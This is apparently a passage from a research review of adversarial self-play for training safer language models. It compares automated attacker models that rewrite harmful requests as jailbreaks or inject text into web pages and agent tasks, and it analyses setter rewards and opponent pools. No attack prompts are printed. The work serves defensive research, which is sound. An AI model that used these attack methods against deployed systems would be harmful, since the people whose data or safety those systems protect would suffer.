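The full method has the lowest average in every column, and the version without a warm start has the highest. The defenders were about equally willing to answer harmless requests. But three runs are very few for results that vary this much. On WildJailbreak, the warm start lowered attack success by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10 points. The HarmBench difference was smaller but clearer, at about twice its standard error. Switching every ten steps instead of every step made almost no difference on WildJailbreak.

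The large spread without a warm start could come from one bad run and two that did about as well as the full method. If so, a warm start may mainly protect against bad runs. The averages alone don't show whether this is what happened.

Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the result to deflecting weak attacks being easier than discovering new ones, the same imbalance that lets a defender dominate an untrained attacker. A capable attacker makes the defender's rewards vary from the start.

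The ablation is consistent with this explanation but does not test it directly, because it measures how robust the defenders were at the end, not how often each side won during training. Defenders trained without a warm-started attacker also improved a great deal over the untrained model, which had failed on 85.9% of the WildJailbreak attacks. The warm-started attackers had more training in total, too. Giving both versions the same amount of attacker training would separate the benefit of training the attacker first from the benefit of training it longer.

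Another comparison supports the point that stronger attackers produce stronger defenders. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time against a defender co-trained with a 14-billion-parameter attacker, compared with 31.7% against one co-trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker. The defender trained with the larger attacker was also more cautious, answering 88.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 95.6%.

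### A warm start that raised attack success

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, also trained the attacker first, but by imitation. An ordinary safety-trained model often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they fine-tuned it on 8,800 rewritten harmful requests covering 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning supplied by another model, and on 20,000 rewritten harmless ones. Co-training then began with the defender and switched sides every 15 steps, giving each side the same number of updates.

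Their ablation seems to contradict AdvGRPO's. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen defender, the results were:

| Training | WildJailbreak attack success | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% |
| Frozen, warm-started attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% |
| Co-training without a warm start | 8.0% | 87.6% |
| Co-training with a warm start | 19.8% | 96.8% |

Here the warm start more than doubled attack success and led the defender to answer more harmless requests. The same happened with a Llama model, where attack success rose from 4.1% to 28.1% and the share of harmless requests answered rose from 84.0% to 95.6%. Wen and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but chance is a less likely explanation because the results agree across two model families.

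The two methods probably differ because AdvGRPO's attacker handles only harmful goals and leaves harmless requests unchanged, while MAGIC's attacker rewrites both. MAGIC's warm start therefore also teaches the attacker to make harmless requests look suspicious, which gives the defender practice at answering them. Without that practice, the defender learns to refuse more, which lowers both attack success and helpfulness. A warm start can therefore improve a defender even when attacks on it succeed more often, so neither attack success nor helpfulness alone is enough to judge a warm start.

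### Starting near an even contest

In *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, October 2026), the defender is an agent that uses tools such as search and calendars. The attacker writes a whole task, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data the tools return, which is harder than rewriting a request. An untrained attacker cannot reliably produce a task that works at all, which is a more basic problem than losing too often. Wang and colleagues therefore give the attacker a warm start by fine-tuning it on about 10,000 adversarial tasks and 10,000 harmless ones. They then update both sides together in every iteration.

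The defender attempts each task several times. It gains a point for acting safely and another for doing the legitimate part of the task, and loses a point for each failure. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average. An attack that works once in eight attempts therefore scores higher than one that never works, which gives the attacker partial credit without a judge that grades near misses. Repeated attempts also make groups with no successes rarer, though each extra attempt takes more compute.

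An attack that always works earns the attacker its highest reward but gives the defender nothing to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore give each task a weight, which multiplies the advantages of both sides:

*w* = 1 + λ · (σ − average σ) / (largest distance of any σ from the average)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the defender's rewards on the task, λ sets the strength of the effect, and the comparison covers tasks built from the same seed. Tasks get more weight when the defender's rewards vary more.

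Their ablation measured the effects of continued attacker training and this weighting. On Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of tests for tool-using agents, attack success was 49.1% for the original model, 31.0% after training against the frozen warm-started attacker, 22.9% when the attacker also kept learning, and 17.8% with the weighting added. Each figure is an average over three runs, with variation of about half a point or less. Weighting only the attacker's updates reduced attack success further, to 14.1%, but accuracy on simulated household tasks fell from 43.7% to 29.1%. Every variant kept the warm start, so the results show the value of continued attacker training but not how the attacker should begin.

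Matches between attackers and defenders saved at different stages provide the best evidence that the contest stayed balanced. The warm-started attacker succeeded against the original defender 55.8% of the time, so co-training began close to an even contest, where the learning signal tends to be strongest. The final attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the original defender but only 49.8% against the final defender, which shows that both sides had improved and remained about evenly matched.

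In MAGIC, by contrast, the trained attacker succeeded on 58.0% of 600 harmful requests against the original Qwen model but only 9.0% against the co-trained defender. The untrained attacker did slightly better against that defender, at 10.5%. Wen and colleagues describe the late stage of training as an equilibrium. It could also be the beginning of disengagement, since at a 9% win rate about 69% of groups of four, the size they use, would contain no successful attack. A different judge scored exchanges during training, so the share during training may have been lower.

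### The influence of the first attacks

An attacker that learns from examples may produce only attacks similar to them, and the defender may then become robust only to that kind of attack. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker's exploration depends heavily on its initial fine-tuning and on the model's capacity.

Their records suggest that the influence is only partial. They classified the attacker's rewrites every 20 steps and found that the warm-started attacker soon used strategies that were rare or absent in its examples, while the attacker without a warm start drifted toward a few dominant strategies. However, one of the new attacks they highlight combines role-play with translation, both of which were already in the fine-tuning data. Defending against new combinations of known strategies is useful practice, but these combinations may never expose a weakness that requires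 a different kind of attack.

In AdvGRPO's warm start, the attacker learns from rewards against GPT-4.1 rather than from example attacks. The warm start still depends on the instructions and opponent that the developers choose, and the attacker later narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests. Wang and colleagues start from a broader set of examples, covering 13 types of attack, 50 kinds of setting and about 7,000 tools. This breadth should leave fewer gaps, but their ablation doesn't vary it, so we don't know how much it helps.

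## Rewarding tasks of intermediate difficulty

Reduced virulence rewards parasites for losing some of their games. Researchers in reinforcement learning similarly reward the side that sets the problems, here called the setter, for problems the learner can solve some of the time. This means the setter is not purely an opponent, because it earns nothing from a problem that nobody can solve. In red-teaming, the attacker is the setter and the defender is the learner, but most of the evidence for this approach comes from mazes, mathematics and programming.

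### A maze with no way out

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained one agent, the learner, to navigate grid mazes that a second agent, the setter, designed. The setter places the learner's starting point, then the goal, then the walls, one block at a time. The learner sees only part of the maze and earns a reward for reaching the goal.

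If the setter's reward is the learner's reward with the sign reversed, the setter does best by walling off the goal of the maze. Every attempt then scores zero, which gives the setter the highest reward available and the learner no signal. This is a worse problem than a strong opponent, because a warm start can help a weak learner catch up with a strong opponent, but no learner can reach a goal that is walled off.

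Dennis and colleagues saw the same thing with a simulated hopping robot, where the setter could apply forces to the joints. They limited the setter's strength at first and raised the limit over 300 iterations. Once the setter reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. Random mazes avoid this problem, but their scattered blocks rarely form walls or corridors, and the mazes do not get harder as the learner improves.

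### Making the setter go first

One fix is to require the setter to do the task itself. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, call their setter Alice and their learner Bob. Alice acts for *t*_A steps and then stops. The environment goes back to its starting state, and Bob has to reach the state where Alice finished. In a second version there is no reset, and Bob has to undo what Alice did. If Bob takes *t*_B steps, the rewards are

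*R*_B = −γ*t*_B

*R*_A = γ · max(0, *t*_B − *t*_A)

where γ is a scaling constant. An episode has a fixed total length *t*_max, and if Bob fails, *t*_B counts as *t*_max − *t*_A.

With a limit of 100 steps, if Alice uses 10 steps and Bob fails, then *t*_B = 90 and Alice earns 80γ. If she uses 40 steps and Bob fails, she earns only 20γ. If Bob solves the 10-step task in 12 steps, she earns 2γ. Alice therefore earns most from the shortest task that Bob cannot do, so she has to find longer tasks as he improves.

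Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, with a finite number of states and fully predictable moves, Bob ends up taking the shortest route between any two states. They assume that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Alice must then earn nothing, because she earns only when Bob takes longer than she did, and he could gain by taking a faster route. Bob also can't be slow on a task that Alice never sets, because she could gain by setting it and doing it quickly.

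In a test on a corridor with 25 positions, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but held him back later, because moving at random never produced a long trip for him to practice. A trained Alice began with easy tasks and moved on to harder ones.

The method needs an environment that the experimenters can reset or that Bob can return to its original state. It also limits Bob's practice to tasks Alice can already do.

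### Regret

Dennis and colleagues removed the need for a demonstration by adding a third agent, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the learner. The setter's reward is an estimate of the learner's regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward the learner achieved:

regret = (antagonist's reward) − (learner's reward)

The setter and the antagonist train to raise this number, and the learner trains to lower it. To reduce noise, each agent makes several attempts, and the program compares the antagonist's best result with the learner's average.

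In the sealed maze both agents score zero, so the regret is zero and the setter gets no reward. A trivial maze also gives a regret near zero, because both agents solve it. The setter is rewarded only for mazes that the antagonist solves and the learner does not. If the agents score higher for reaching the goal quickly, the easiest such maze earns the setter the most reward. Dennis and colleagues call this method PAIRED.

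They tested it on mazes that people had designed and that none of the agents had seen, using five training runs and ten trials per run:

| Setter during training | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0% | 0% |
| Pure opponent | 10% | 0% |
| Regret (PAIRED) | 40% | 18% |

The 18% is nine successes in 50 trials, so PAIRED agents were still poor at the hardest maze. But the comparison with pure opposition is clear, because the two setters differed only in whether an antagonist was present.

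The regret estimate depends on the antagonist's skill, because a solvable maze that is too hard for both agents gets the same estimate as a sealed one. Regret is also highest when the learner fails every time, which leaves it no successes to compare with its failures. PAIRED relies on the preference for easy mazes to keep the learner close to success.

### Learnability

A more direct option is to reward the setter for the learning signal itself. If the learner solves a task with probability *p*, the task's learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), the same quantity that gave the slope of the win rate. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* = ½. Measuring it takes repeated attempts at the task, but no demonstration or third agent.

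Learnability gives the same score to an impossible task and to one that the learner may be able to solve later, because *p* is zero for both. It also does not distinguish skill from luck, so guessing coin tosses would earn the maximum score. PAIRED subtracts the average attempt from the best, but this does not remove the problem, because a lucky antagonist creates apparent regret on a coin toss.

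### Language models that write their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, applied the idea to a language model that both sets and solves programming problems. In the setter's role, the model writes a short Python program and an input for it. A computer runs the program to get the true output. The model then has to predict the output, work out an input that would produce it, or reconstruct a program from examples. The solver makes eight attempts at each task, and the setter's reward depends on *p*, the share that succeed:

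*r* = 1 − *p* if 0 < *p* < 1, and *r* = 0 if *p* = 0 or *p* = 1

This difference between the solver's best and average results is PAIRED's estimate of regret, with the solver as its own antagonist. If at least one attempt succeeds, the best result is 1 and the average is *p*, so the difference is 1 − *p*. If all attempts fail, the difference is zero.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, use two separate models that start as copies of one base model. Nobody supplies answers to the problems, so the solver's most common answer stands in for the truth. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) gives the setter's reward as

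*r* = 1 − 2|*m* − ½|

where *m* is the share of attempts that agree on the most common answer. The reward peaks when half of them agree. The setter also loses reward for problems that closely resemble others in the same batch.

The table shows how each rule would score a task after eight attempts. The last column applies R-Zero's formula to the true success rate, which is not available to R-Zero. Learnability is multiplied by four so that its maximum is also 1.

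| Successes in eight | Pure opposition | Absolute Zero | Learnability × 4 | R-Zero's formula on the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero gives its highest possible reward, 0.875, for a task solved in one of eight attempts. R-Zero's reward for the same task depends on the seven wrong answers. If they all differ or are all the same, the reward is 0.25. If four of them agree, *m* = ½ and the setter earns the full 1. If all eight attempts give the same wrong answer, the setter earns nothing, although the solver has a great deal to learn. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises a related objection, that the formula measures how confused the solver is rather than whether solving the problem would teach it the skill that matters.

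In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) added the 50% target to Absolute Zero, using true success rates, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%. This is a small difference from one system, but it doesn't support the idea that a 50% success rate is always best. Absolute Zero may tolerate harder tasks because it compares each attempt with the average for its type of task, so a task that the solver rarely solves can still produce an update. GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task.

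The task setter's reward may not matter very much. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score on coding and mathematics from 39.8 to 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the score still reached 45.4, so training the setter accounted for 1.4 of the 7 points.

### Hard problems that teach nothing

Rewarding difficulty can encourage the setter to make problems hard in useless ways. Bailey, Wen and colleagues studied this in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), using formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every proof. They began with 3,323 target theorems. For each one still unproved, the setter wrote a related, simpler theorem for the solver to practice on. The setter's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, but it was zero if no attempt succeeded or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch.

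With this reward alone, the setter drifted toward long statements that joined several claims with "or". Such statements eventually made up over 80% of its output, compared with under 10% of the target theorems, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The long statements earned the reward because the solver proved some of them some of the time. The setter produced more usable practice problems than before, but the extra practice did not help the solver prove more target theorems.

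Bailey and colleagues' remedy is to add a third model, the Guide, which scores each practice theorem on how relevant it is to the target, how simple its conclusion is and whether it avoids unnecessary assumptions. The setter's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by this score, so a convoluted theorem earns nothing even if its difficulty suits the solver.

The Guide kept the theorems short, and the solver proved more targets at every stage of training. Curves fitted to the results level off at 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point gap is only slightly larger than the 1.1% by which the fitted limit varies, so the benefit is probably real but small. The Guide succeeded against "or" statements partly because Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions after inspecting the faults in a long trial run. Those instructions give a score of zero to conclusions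 that string together unrelated alternatives, but a setter could still find a fault that nobody has listed.

Their other comparisons suggest that the target theorems mattered more than the Guide. With neither targets nor a Guide, the setter wrote plenty of difficult theorems, but the solver did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. The solver did much better when the setter had targets but no Guide. Freezing the setter also prevented the drift, but the solver soon mastered everything a frozen setter could write. That solver did better than the one whose setter had neither targets nor a Guide, but worse than the two whose setters had targets and kept learning.

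The setter can also lose its learning signal. In one run, Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with an algorithm related to GRPO that made its answers nearly identical from one attempt to the next. Success rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the setter gets zero reward, so the setter stopped learning.

### Filtering tasks before training

Every theorem in that study had a reliable checker. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, examined what happens when invalid tasks can get through. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote Python programs and predicted their output, much as in Absolute Zero. Pu and colleagues varied three things:

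- **The filter.** When it was on, a program entered training only if it ran without error and gave the same output twice. When it was off, any readable program could enter.
- **The solver's reward.** It depended either on the true output or on how many of the solver's other attempts gave the same answer.
- **The setter's reward.** It depended on how often the solver failed, measured against either the true output or the output the setter had claimed.

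They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language whose programs always return one whole number. The untrained model scored about 14% on Python and 53% on the artificial language.

| Filter | Setter's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
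| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

On Python, even a solver trained without true answers improved greatly with the filter, but every version collapsed without it. Rewarding agreement led the solver to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. When the reward was for matching the true output, the setter filled the training pool with programs whose output changes from run to run, which left the solver no stable answer to learn.

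The results in the artificial language qualify this conclusion. Programs in that language cannot give ambiguous outputs, and solvers rewarded for true answers stayed near their starting level without the filter, so the reward still matters. The Python tasks needed a guarantee that each had one right answer, and a filter is one way to provide it.

Pu and colleagues also report a result they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. With the filter off and the solver rewarded for agreement, the solver collapsed faster when the setter used the true outputs than when it used its own claims. They attribute this to the better-informed setter writing cleaner tasks, which make it easier for all the solver's attempts to settle on one answer. No experiment isolates this mechanism. The paradox applies only to the speed of collapse. Both Python runs ended near zero, and in the artificial language the solver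 with the better-informed setter finished higher, at 38% against 18%.

Letting even a small share of invalid programs through the filter did damage before test scores showed it. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. At 40%, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.4%, but the average over several kinds of test was still slightly above its starting level. The exact thresholds are uncertain. A 5% leak from the start left accuracy at 66.8%, but the same leak introduced after 150 steps left it at 48.1%, which suggests that results vary a good deal between runs.

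Neither study's remedy replaces the other's. Filtering out tasks with no right answer still leaves pointless ones, which need a separate remedy. In Bailey and colleagues' study, Lean guaranteed that every accepted proof was correct, but the setter still drifted into useless theorems.

### What red-teaming can borrow

Red-teaming can also produce tasks that the defender cannot win. If an attacker turns a harmless seed into a harmful request but the training program still labels it harmless, the defender loses whether it answers or refuses. In a zero-sum game, the attacker then earns full reward and the defender learns nothing useful. GPT-Red's automatic checks guard against this kind of win by giving zero reward to submissions that break the rules.

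The other fixes could plausibly be adapted to red-teaming. Following Sukhbaatar and colleagues, developers could require the attacker to supply a reply to its own prompt that the judge would accept as safe and helpful. Following Dennis and colleagues, they could add a second defender and reward attacks that succeed against the first defender but not the second. These high-regret attacks expose faults that the second defender does not have, so training can presumably remove them from the first. None of the published red-teaming work described so far reports testing either idea.

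Verification carries over less well to red-teaming. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, concludes that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they are not. Most red-teaming depends on a language model as judge. If the judge's verdicts on a borderline reply are inconsistent, the defender appears to succeed about half the time, and a reward for learnability would steer the attacker towards those cases. Judging each reply twice and discarding exchanges with conflicting verdicts would copy Absolute Zero's check on its programs, but it would miss the judge's consistent errors.

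The largest difference is that a maze is useful only for training the learner, whereas an attack also reveals a weakness in the defender. Rewards for intermediate difficulty therefore share the main drawback of handicaps, since an attack that works every time earns nothing under learnability or Absolute Zero's rule. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries would fail all eight attempts 99.2% of the time and look harmless, yet it would succeed about 1,000 times in a million uses. Pure opposition properly rewards the attack that always works, but it also misses the rare one, which can be found only with many more attempts.

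Developers can avoid part of this conflict by separating the attacker's reward from the choice of training tasks, as AgentSafeEvo does with its task weights. A reliable attack then keeps its high reward even when the defender learns little from it. Developers could also store such attacks and train the defender on examples of good replies to them. This works even when the defender never produces a good reply on its own.

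## Cycling, forgetting and the choice of past opponents

An agent has forgotten when it loses to an old opponent it could once beat. For example, a defender that learned to block an attack early in training may fail to block it later. Forgetting often accompanies cycling. In both cases the rewards keep varying, unlike in disengagement, and both sides keep learning, but their gains don't accumulate.

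Cycling and forgetting can have different causes. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules produce the cycle because no single move beats both rock and paper, so a player who can rely on only one move at a time has to give up one win to gain another.

A language-model defender reads each attack before it replies, so it can in principle resist two kinds of attack at once. It can still lose one defense while learning another, because training changes the same network and the current games no longer reward the older skill. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a resulting cycle in which the defender learns to resist one pattern of attack and forgets how to resist an earlier one, the attacker goes back to the earlier pattern, and the defender has to learn to resist it again.

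Practice against old attacks can fix forgetting, since one defender can learn to stop both old and new attacks. But in rock-paper-scissors every move loses to another, so the best a player can do, even with unlimited practice, is mix the three.

### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

A rock-paper-scissors program that starts with rock and always plays the best response to its own previous move will play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and repeat this cycle forever.

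In fictitious play, which Brown proposed in *Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play* (1951), the program instead plays the best reply to the average of all past moves. If rock, paper and scissors make up shares *r*, *p* and *s* of those moves, and a win counts +1 and a loss −1, then rock scores *s* − *p* on average, paper scores *r* − *s*, and scissors scores *p* − *r*. After one rock and one paper, these scores are −½, +½ and 0, so the program plays paper again. In the table, when two moves tie, the program switches to the one it didn't just play.

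| Round | Reply to the latest move | Reply to the average | Rock, paper and scissors so far (reply to the average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 |
| 9 | Scissors | Rock | 4, 2, 3 |
| 12 | Scissors | Paper | 4, 5, 3 |
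| 300 | Scissors | Paper | 100, 101, 99 |

The current move still goes round, now in runs of three, but the averages approach one third each, which is the Nash equilibrium.

Replying to the latest move also produces equal thirds here, but only because the game is symmetrical. If a win with rock counts double, the equilibrium becomes one quarter rock, one half paper and one quarter scissors. Replying to the latest move still produces equal thirds, which an opponent could beat by always playing rock. Fictitious play moves toward the equilibrium because its replies take into account how much each win is worth.

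In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951), Robinson proved that the averages converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. In 1964, Shapley used a game with three strategies per player to show that the averages may never settle when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. Many red-teaming games are not zero-sum either.

Deep learning also departs from the theorem's assumptions. Robinson's players calculate an exact best response, while training moves a neural network only a few noisy steps toward one. The speed that the proof guarantees falls sharply as the number of possible strategies grows, and in deep learning that number is enormous. The theorem also concerns the average of all past play, whereas developers usually keep only the last network, which is a reply to that average. Heinrich and Silver dealt with this last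 problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) by training a second network to imitate the agent's own past behavior. Most of the systems below borrow only the idea of training against the past.

### Which past opponents to keep

Rosin and Belew applied the idea to evolving populations in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997). Their hall of fame saves the best individual from each generation, and new individuals play against a sample of these as well as current opponents, so an individual loses points if it beats current opponents by giving up an old skill.

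In self-play, the equivalent is to save copies of the network during training and draw opponents from them at random. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024), a software library for choosing what an agent trains on, calls this fictitious self-play. As training continues, the pool fills up with older, weaker copies. With 100 saved copies, only one game in 100 is against the newest.

Bansal and colleagues drew opponents uniformly at random from versions δ*v* to *v*, where *v* is the number of the latest version and δ is between 0 and 1. At version 1,000, for example, δ = 0.5 gives a window from 500 to 1,000. With δ = 1, the learner always meets the latest opponent, and with δ = 0 it can meet any past version. They found that training against only the latest opponent let one side pull ahead early, after which the other couldn't recover, while random older opponents made training more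 stable. Past opponents can therefore also help with disengagement, because they give a weak learner some opponents it can beat.

OpenAI Five, a team of agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains how the program chose among the past versions. Each had a quality score *q*, and the program drew version *i* with probability

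*p*ᵢ = e^(*q*ᵢ) / (sum of e^*q* over the pool)

A new version joined the pool every ten iterations, with a score equal to the highest already there. When the current team beat version *i*, that version's score fell by 0.01/(*N*·*p*ᵢ), where *N* is the number of stored versions. If the current team lost, the score didn't change.

Dividing by *p*ᵢ compensates for how often each version plays. On average, a version's score falls by 0.01·*x*ᵢ/*N* for each game against the pool, where *x*ᵢ is the current team's win rate against it. In a pool of four, if one version loses 95% of its games and another loses 10%, the gap between their scores would grow by about 2.1 over 1,000 games against the pool. The version that loses 10% would then be about eight times as likely to play as the other. If win rates never changed, the gap would keep growing until nearly all games against the pool went to the hardest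 version.

### Weighting opponents by win rate

Prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP) uses the win rates directly. DeepMind developed it for AlphaStar, a league of agents that learned the strategy game StarCraft II. If the learner beats stored opponent *i* with probability *x*ᵢ, the program draws that opponent with probability

*f*(*x*ᵢ) / (sum of *f*(*x*) over the pool)

The weight (1 − *x*)² favors opponents that usually beat the learner, while *x*(1 − *x*), the learnability formula again, favors even contests. The table shows several rules applied to a pool of four opponents. The last row gives the average of *x*(1 − *x*) over all games, a rough measure of how much learning signal each rule provides.

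| Learner's win rate | Equal shares | (1 − *x*)^½ | (1 − *x*)² | *x*(1 − *x*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 9% | 0.2% | 8% |
| 70% | 25% | 23% | 8% | 35% |
| 50% | 25% | 29% | 22% | 42% |
| 10% | 25% | 39% | 70% | 15% |
| **Average *x*(1 − *x*)** | 0.149 | 0.160 | 0.134 | 0.196 |

With this pool, weighting opponents by (1 − *x*)² provides less signal than choosing them at random, because 70% of the games are against an opponent that the learner rarely beats. If the learner beat that opponent 1% of the time, its share would rise to 74%. About 92% of GRPO groups of eight against it would have equal rewards, so roughly two thirds of all groups would provide no signal. Weighting by *x*(1 − *x*) would give the same opponent 2% of the games.

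Favoring hard opponents works better when the learner is ahead of the whole pool, as it often is against its own past versions, because the hardest opponent is then also the most evenly matched. If the learner's win rates are 99%, 95%, 80% and 60%, (1 − *x*)² puts 79% of the games on the last opponent and provides an average signal of 0.222, compared with 0.187 for *x*(1 − *x*). A defender may not be ahead of its pool of attackers, since they may have improved faster. If every opponent in the pool wins 99% of the time, no weighting helps, because weighting only changes how the games are divided among those opponents.

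Another drawback of the (1 − *x*)² rule is that the learner rarely plays opponents it usually beats. In the first pool, the opponent that loses 95% of the time plays only about once in 460 games. If the learner forgets how to beat it, the recorded win rate may stay out of date for a long time. Separate test games against the whole pool would avoid this, but they would require more computing.

PFSP is therefore a family of rules, and results for one may not hold for another. Syllabus defines it as choosing the opponent with the highest win rate against the learner. Under that rule, the learner in the example would play every game against the last opponent.

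### Tests in games

The largest reported benefit comes from simulated drones. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained three pursuers to catch one evader. Each side played half its games against the latest opponent and the rest against opponents chosen by the (1 − *x*)² rule. Here *x* was a score rather than a plain win rate. Pursuers scored more for a quick catch, nothing if they crashed or the evader escaped, and the full score if the evader crashed by itself. Pursuers therefore stopped practicing against evaders that kept crashing.

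The table shows how often pursuers caught evaders within ten seconds, over 10,000 test episodes per pairing:

| Pursuers trained against | Hand-written evader | Evader trained on latest pursuers only | Evader trained with PFSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written evader | 65.2% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| Latest evader only | 69.3% | 50.9% | 22.5% |
| PFSP pool | 88.1% | 93.3% | 88.4% |

The PFSP pursuers also did better against the hand-written evader, which was not in their pool of learned opponents, so the benefit goes beyond remembering old opponents. The 10,000 episodes make each percentage precise, but they don't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

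*FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) reports more mixed results from a simple two-player fighting game whose attacks and movements counter one another much as in rock-paper-scissors. It compares PFSP with two versions of ordinary self-play and with EMAgnet, which keeps the policy close to a running average of its own past parameters. Each method had five training runs of 25 million steps. PFSP played 80% of its games against the current version and the rest against opponents drawn from 16 saved versions, with the weight (1 − *x*)^½. One of the ordinary self-play versions shared PFSP's other training settings, so the two differed mainly in their choice of opponents.

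The PFSP agents had a positive average score against every other method. McDonald and colleagues then froze each final agent and trained new opponents to beat it. This measures exploitability, or how much a dedicated opponent can win from a fixed policy. EMAgnet was the easiest to exploit, although it had beaten both versions of ordinary self-play head to head. PFSP was significantly less exploitable than EMAgnet, but not significantly different from either of the ordinary versions.

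In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can do as well as possible against a pool of opponents and still be easy to exploit. Against an even mix of rock, paper and scissors players, every move has the same average payoff, so always playing rock is as good as any other strategy. But a new opponent could beat it every time by playing paper. Training against past opponents produces a good reply to those opponents, and that reply may be far from the equilibrium mix.

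The comparison doesn't establish that PFSP has no effect on exploitability. Five runs can be too few to detect a moderate difference, only a fifth of the games used the pool, and McDonald and colleagues did little tuning. The results from their dedicated opponents are also only a lower limit on exploitability, since a better-trained opponent might win more.

The drone and fighting-game studies both favored hard opponents, so neither tests *x*(1 − *x*). The nearest evidence is about choosing tasks, which Sullivan and colleagues sampled by learnability in four environments. This clearly beat random sampling in Crafter, a Minecraft-like game in which they had made about 90% of the tasks impossible, but only matched random sampling on a set of arcade-style games. In the dungeon game NetHack, it sped up early learning but gave a lower final score. It brought no noticeable improvement in a large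 multiplayer game. These results suggest that the rule helps most when many of the available choices are hopeless.

### Training a defender against every earlier attacker

Wang, Li and colleagues apply the pool to web agents in a method called ARLAS. The defender carries out tasks on simulated web pages and holds made-up private information, such as a password. At each step, the attacker adds text to the page to make the defender leak it. The attacker wins if anything leaks. If nothing leaks, the defender wins if it finishes the task, and both lose if it fails.

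Both models start by imitating larger models. In each iteration after that, the defender meets attackers drawn with equal probability from all saved versions. The attacker trains against only the latest defender, because Wang and colleagues want it to find new attacks instead of repeating ones that work only on outdated defenders. By iteration 15, only about one in 15 of the defender's games is against the newest attacker.

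The program draws an attacker separately for each episode, so attempts in the same GRPO group can face different attackers. Some of the difference in their rewards then comes from which attacker they faced rather than from the defender's behavior. Using the same saved attacker for every attempt in a group would remove this noise.

For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the ablation gave these leak rates on unseen tasks, averaged over three runs:

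| Defender | Attacker trained without the pool | Attacker trained with the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11% | 55% |
| Trained on the latest attacker only | 10% | 41% |
| Trained on all earlier attackers | 6% | 34% |

The pool made the defender safer against both attackers. It had a much larger effect on the attacker, even though the attacker met only the latest defender in both versions. Without the pool, the attacker ended up weaker than the warm-started attacker, which had a 16% success rate against the untrained model. Disengagement could explain this at least as well as cycling. A defender that trains against only the latest attacker may learn to block it so reliably that the attacker has nothing left to learn from, while a defender that trains against varied attackers may still lose to it sometimes.

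On AgentDojo, a separate set of tasks and attacks, the leak rate was 5.4% with the pool, 6.6% without it and 6.3% for the untrained model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the pool is critical to robustness, but their adaptation of SPAG, an earlier method that always pairs the latest attacker with the latest defender, reached the same 5.4% without a pool.

### Pools for both sides

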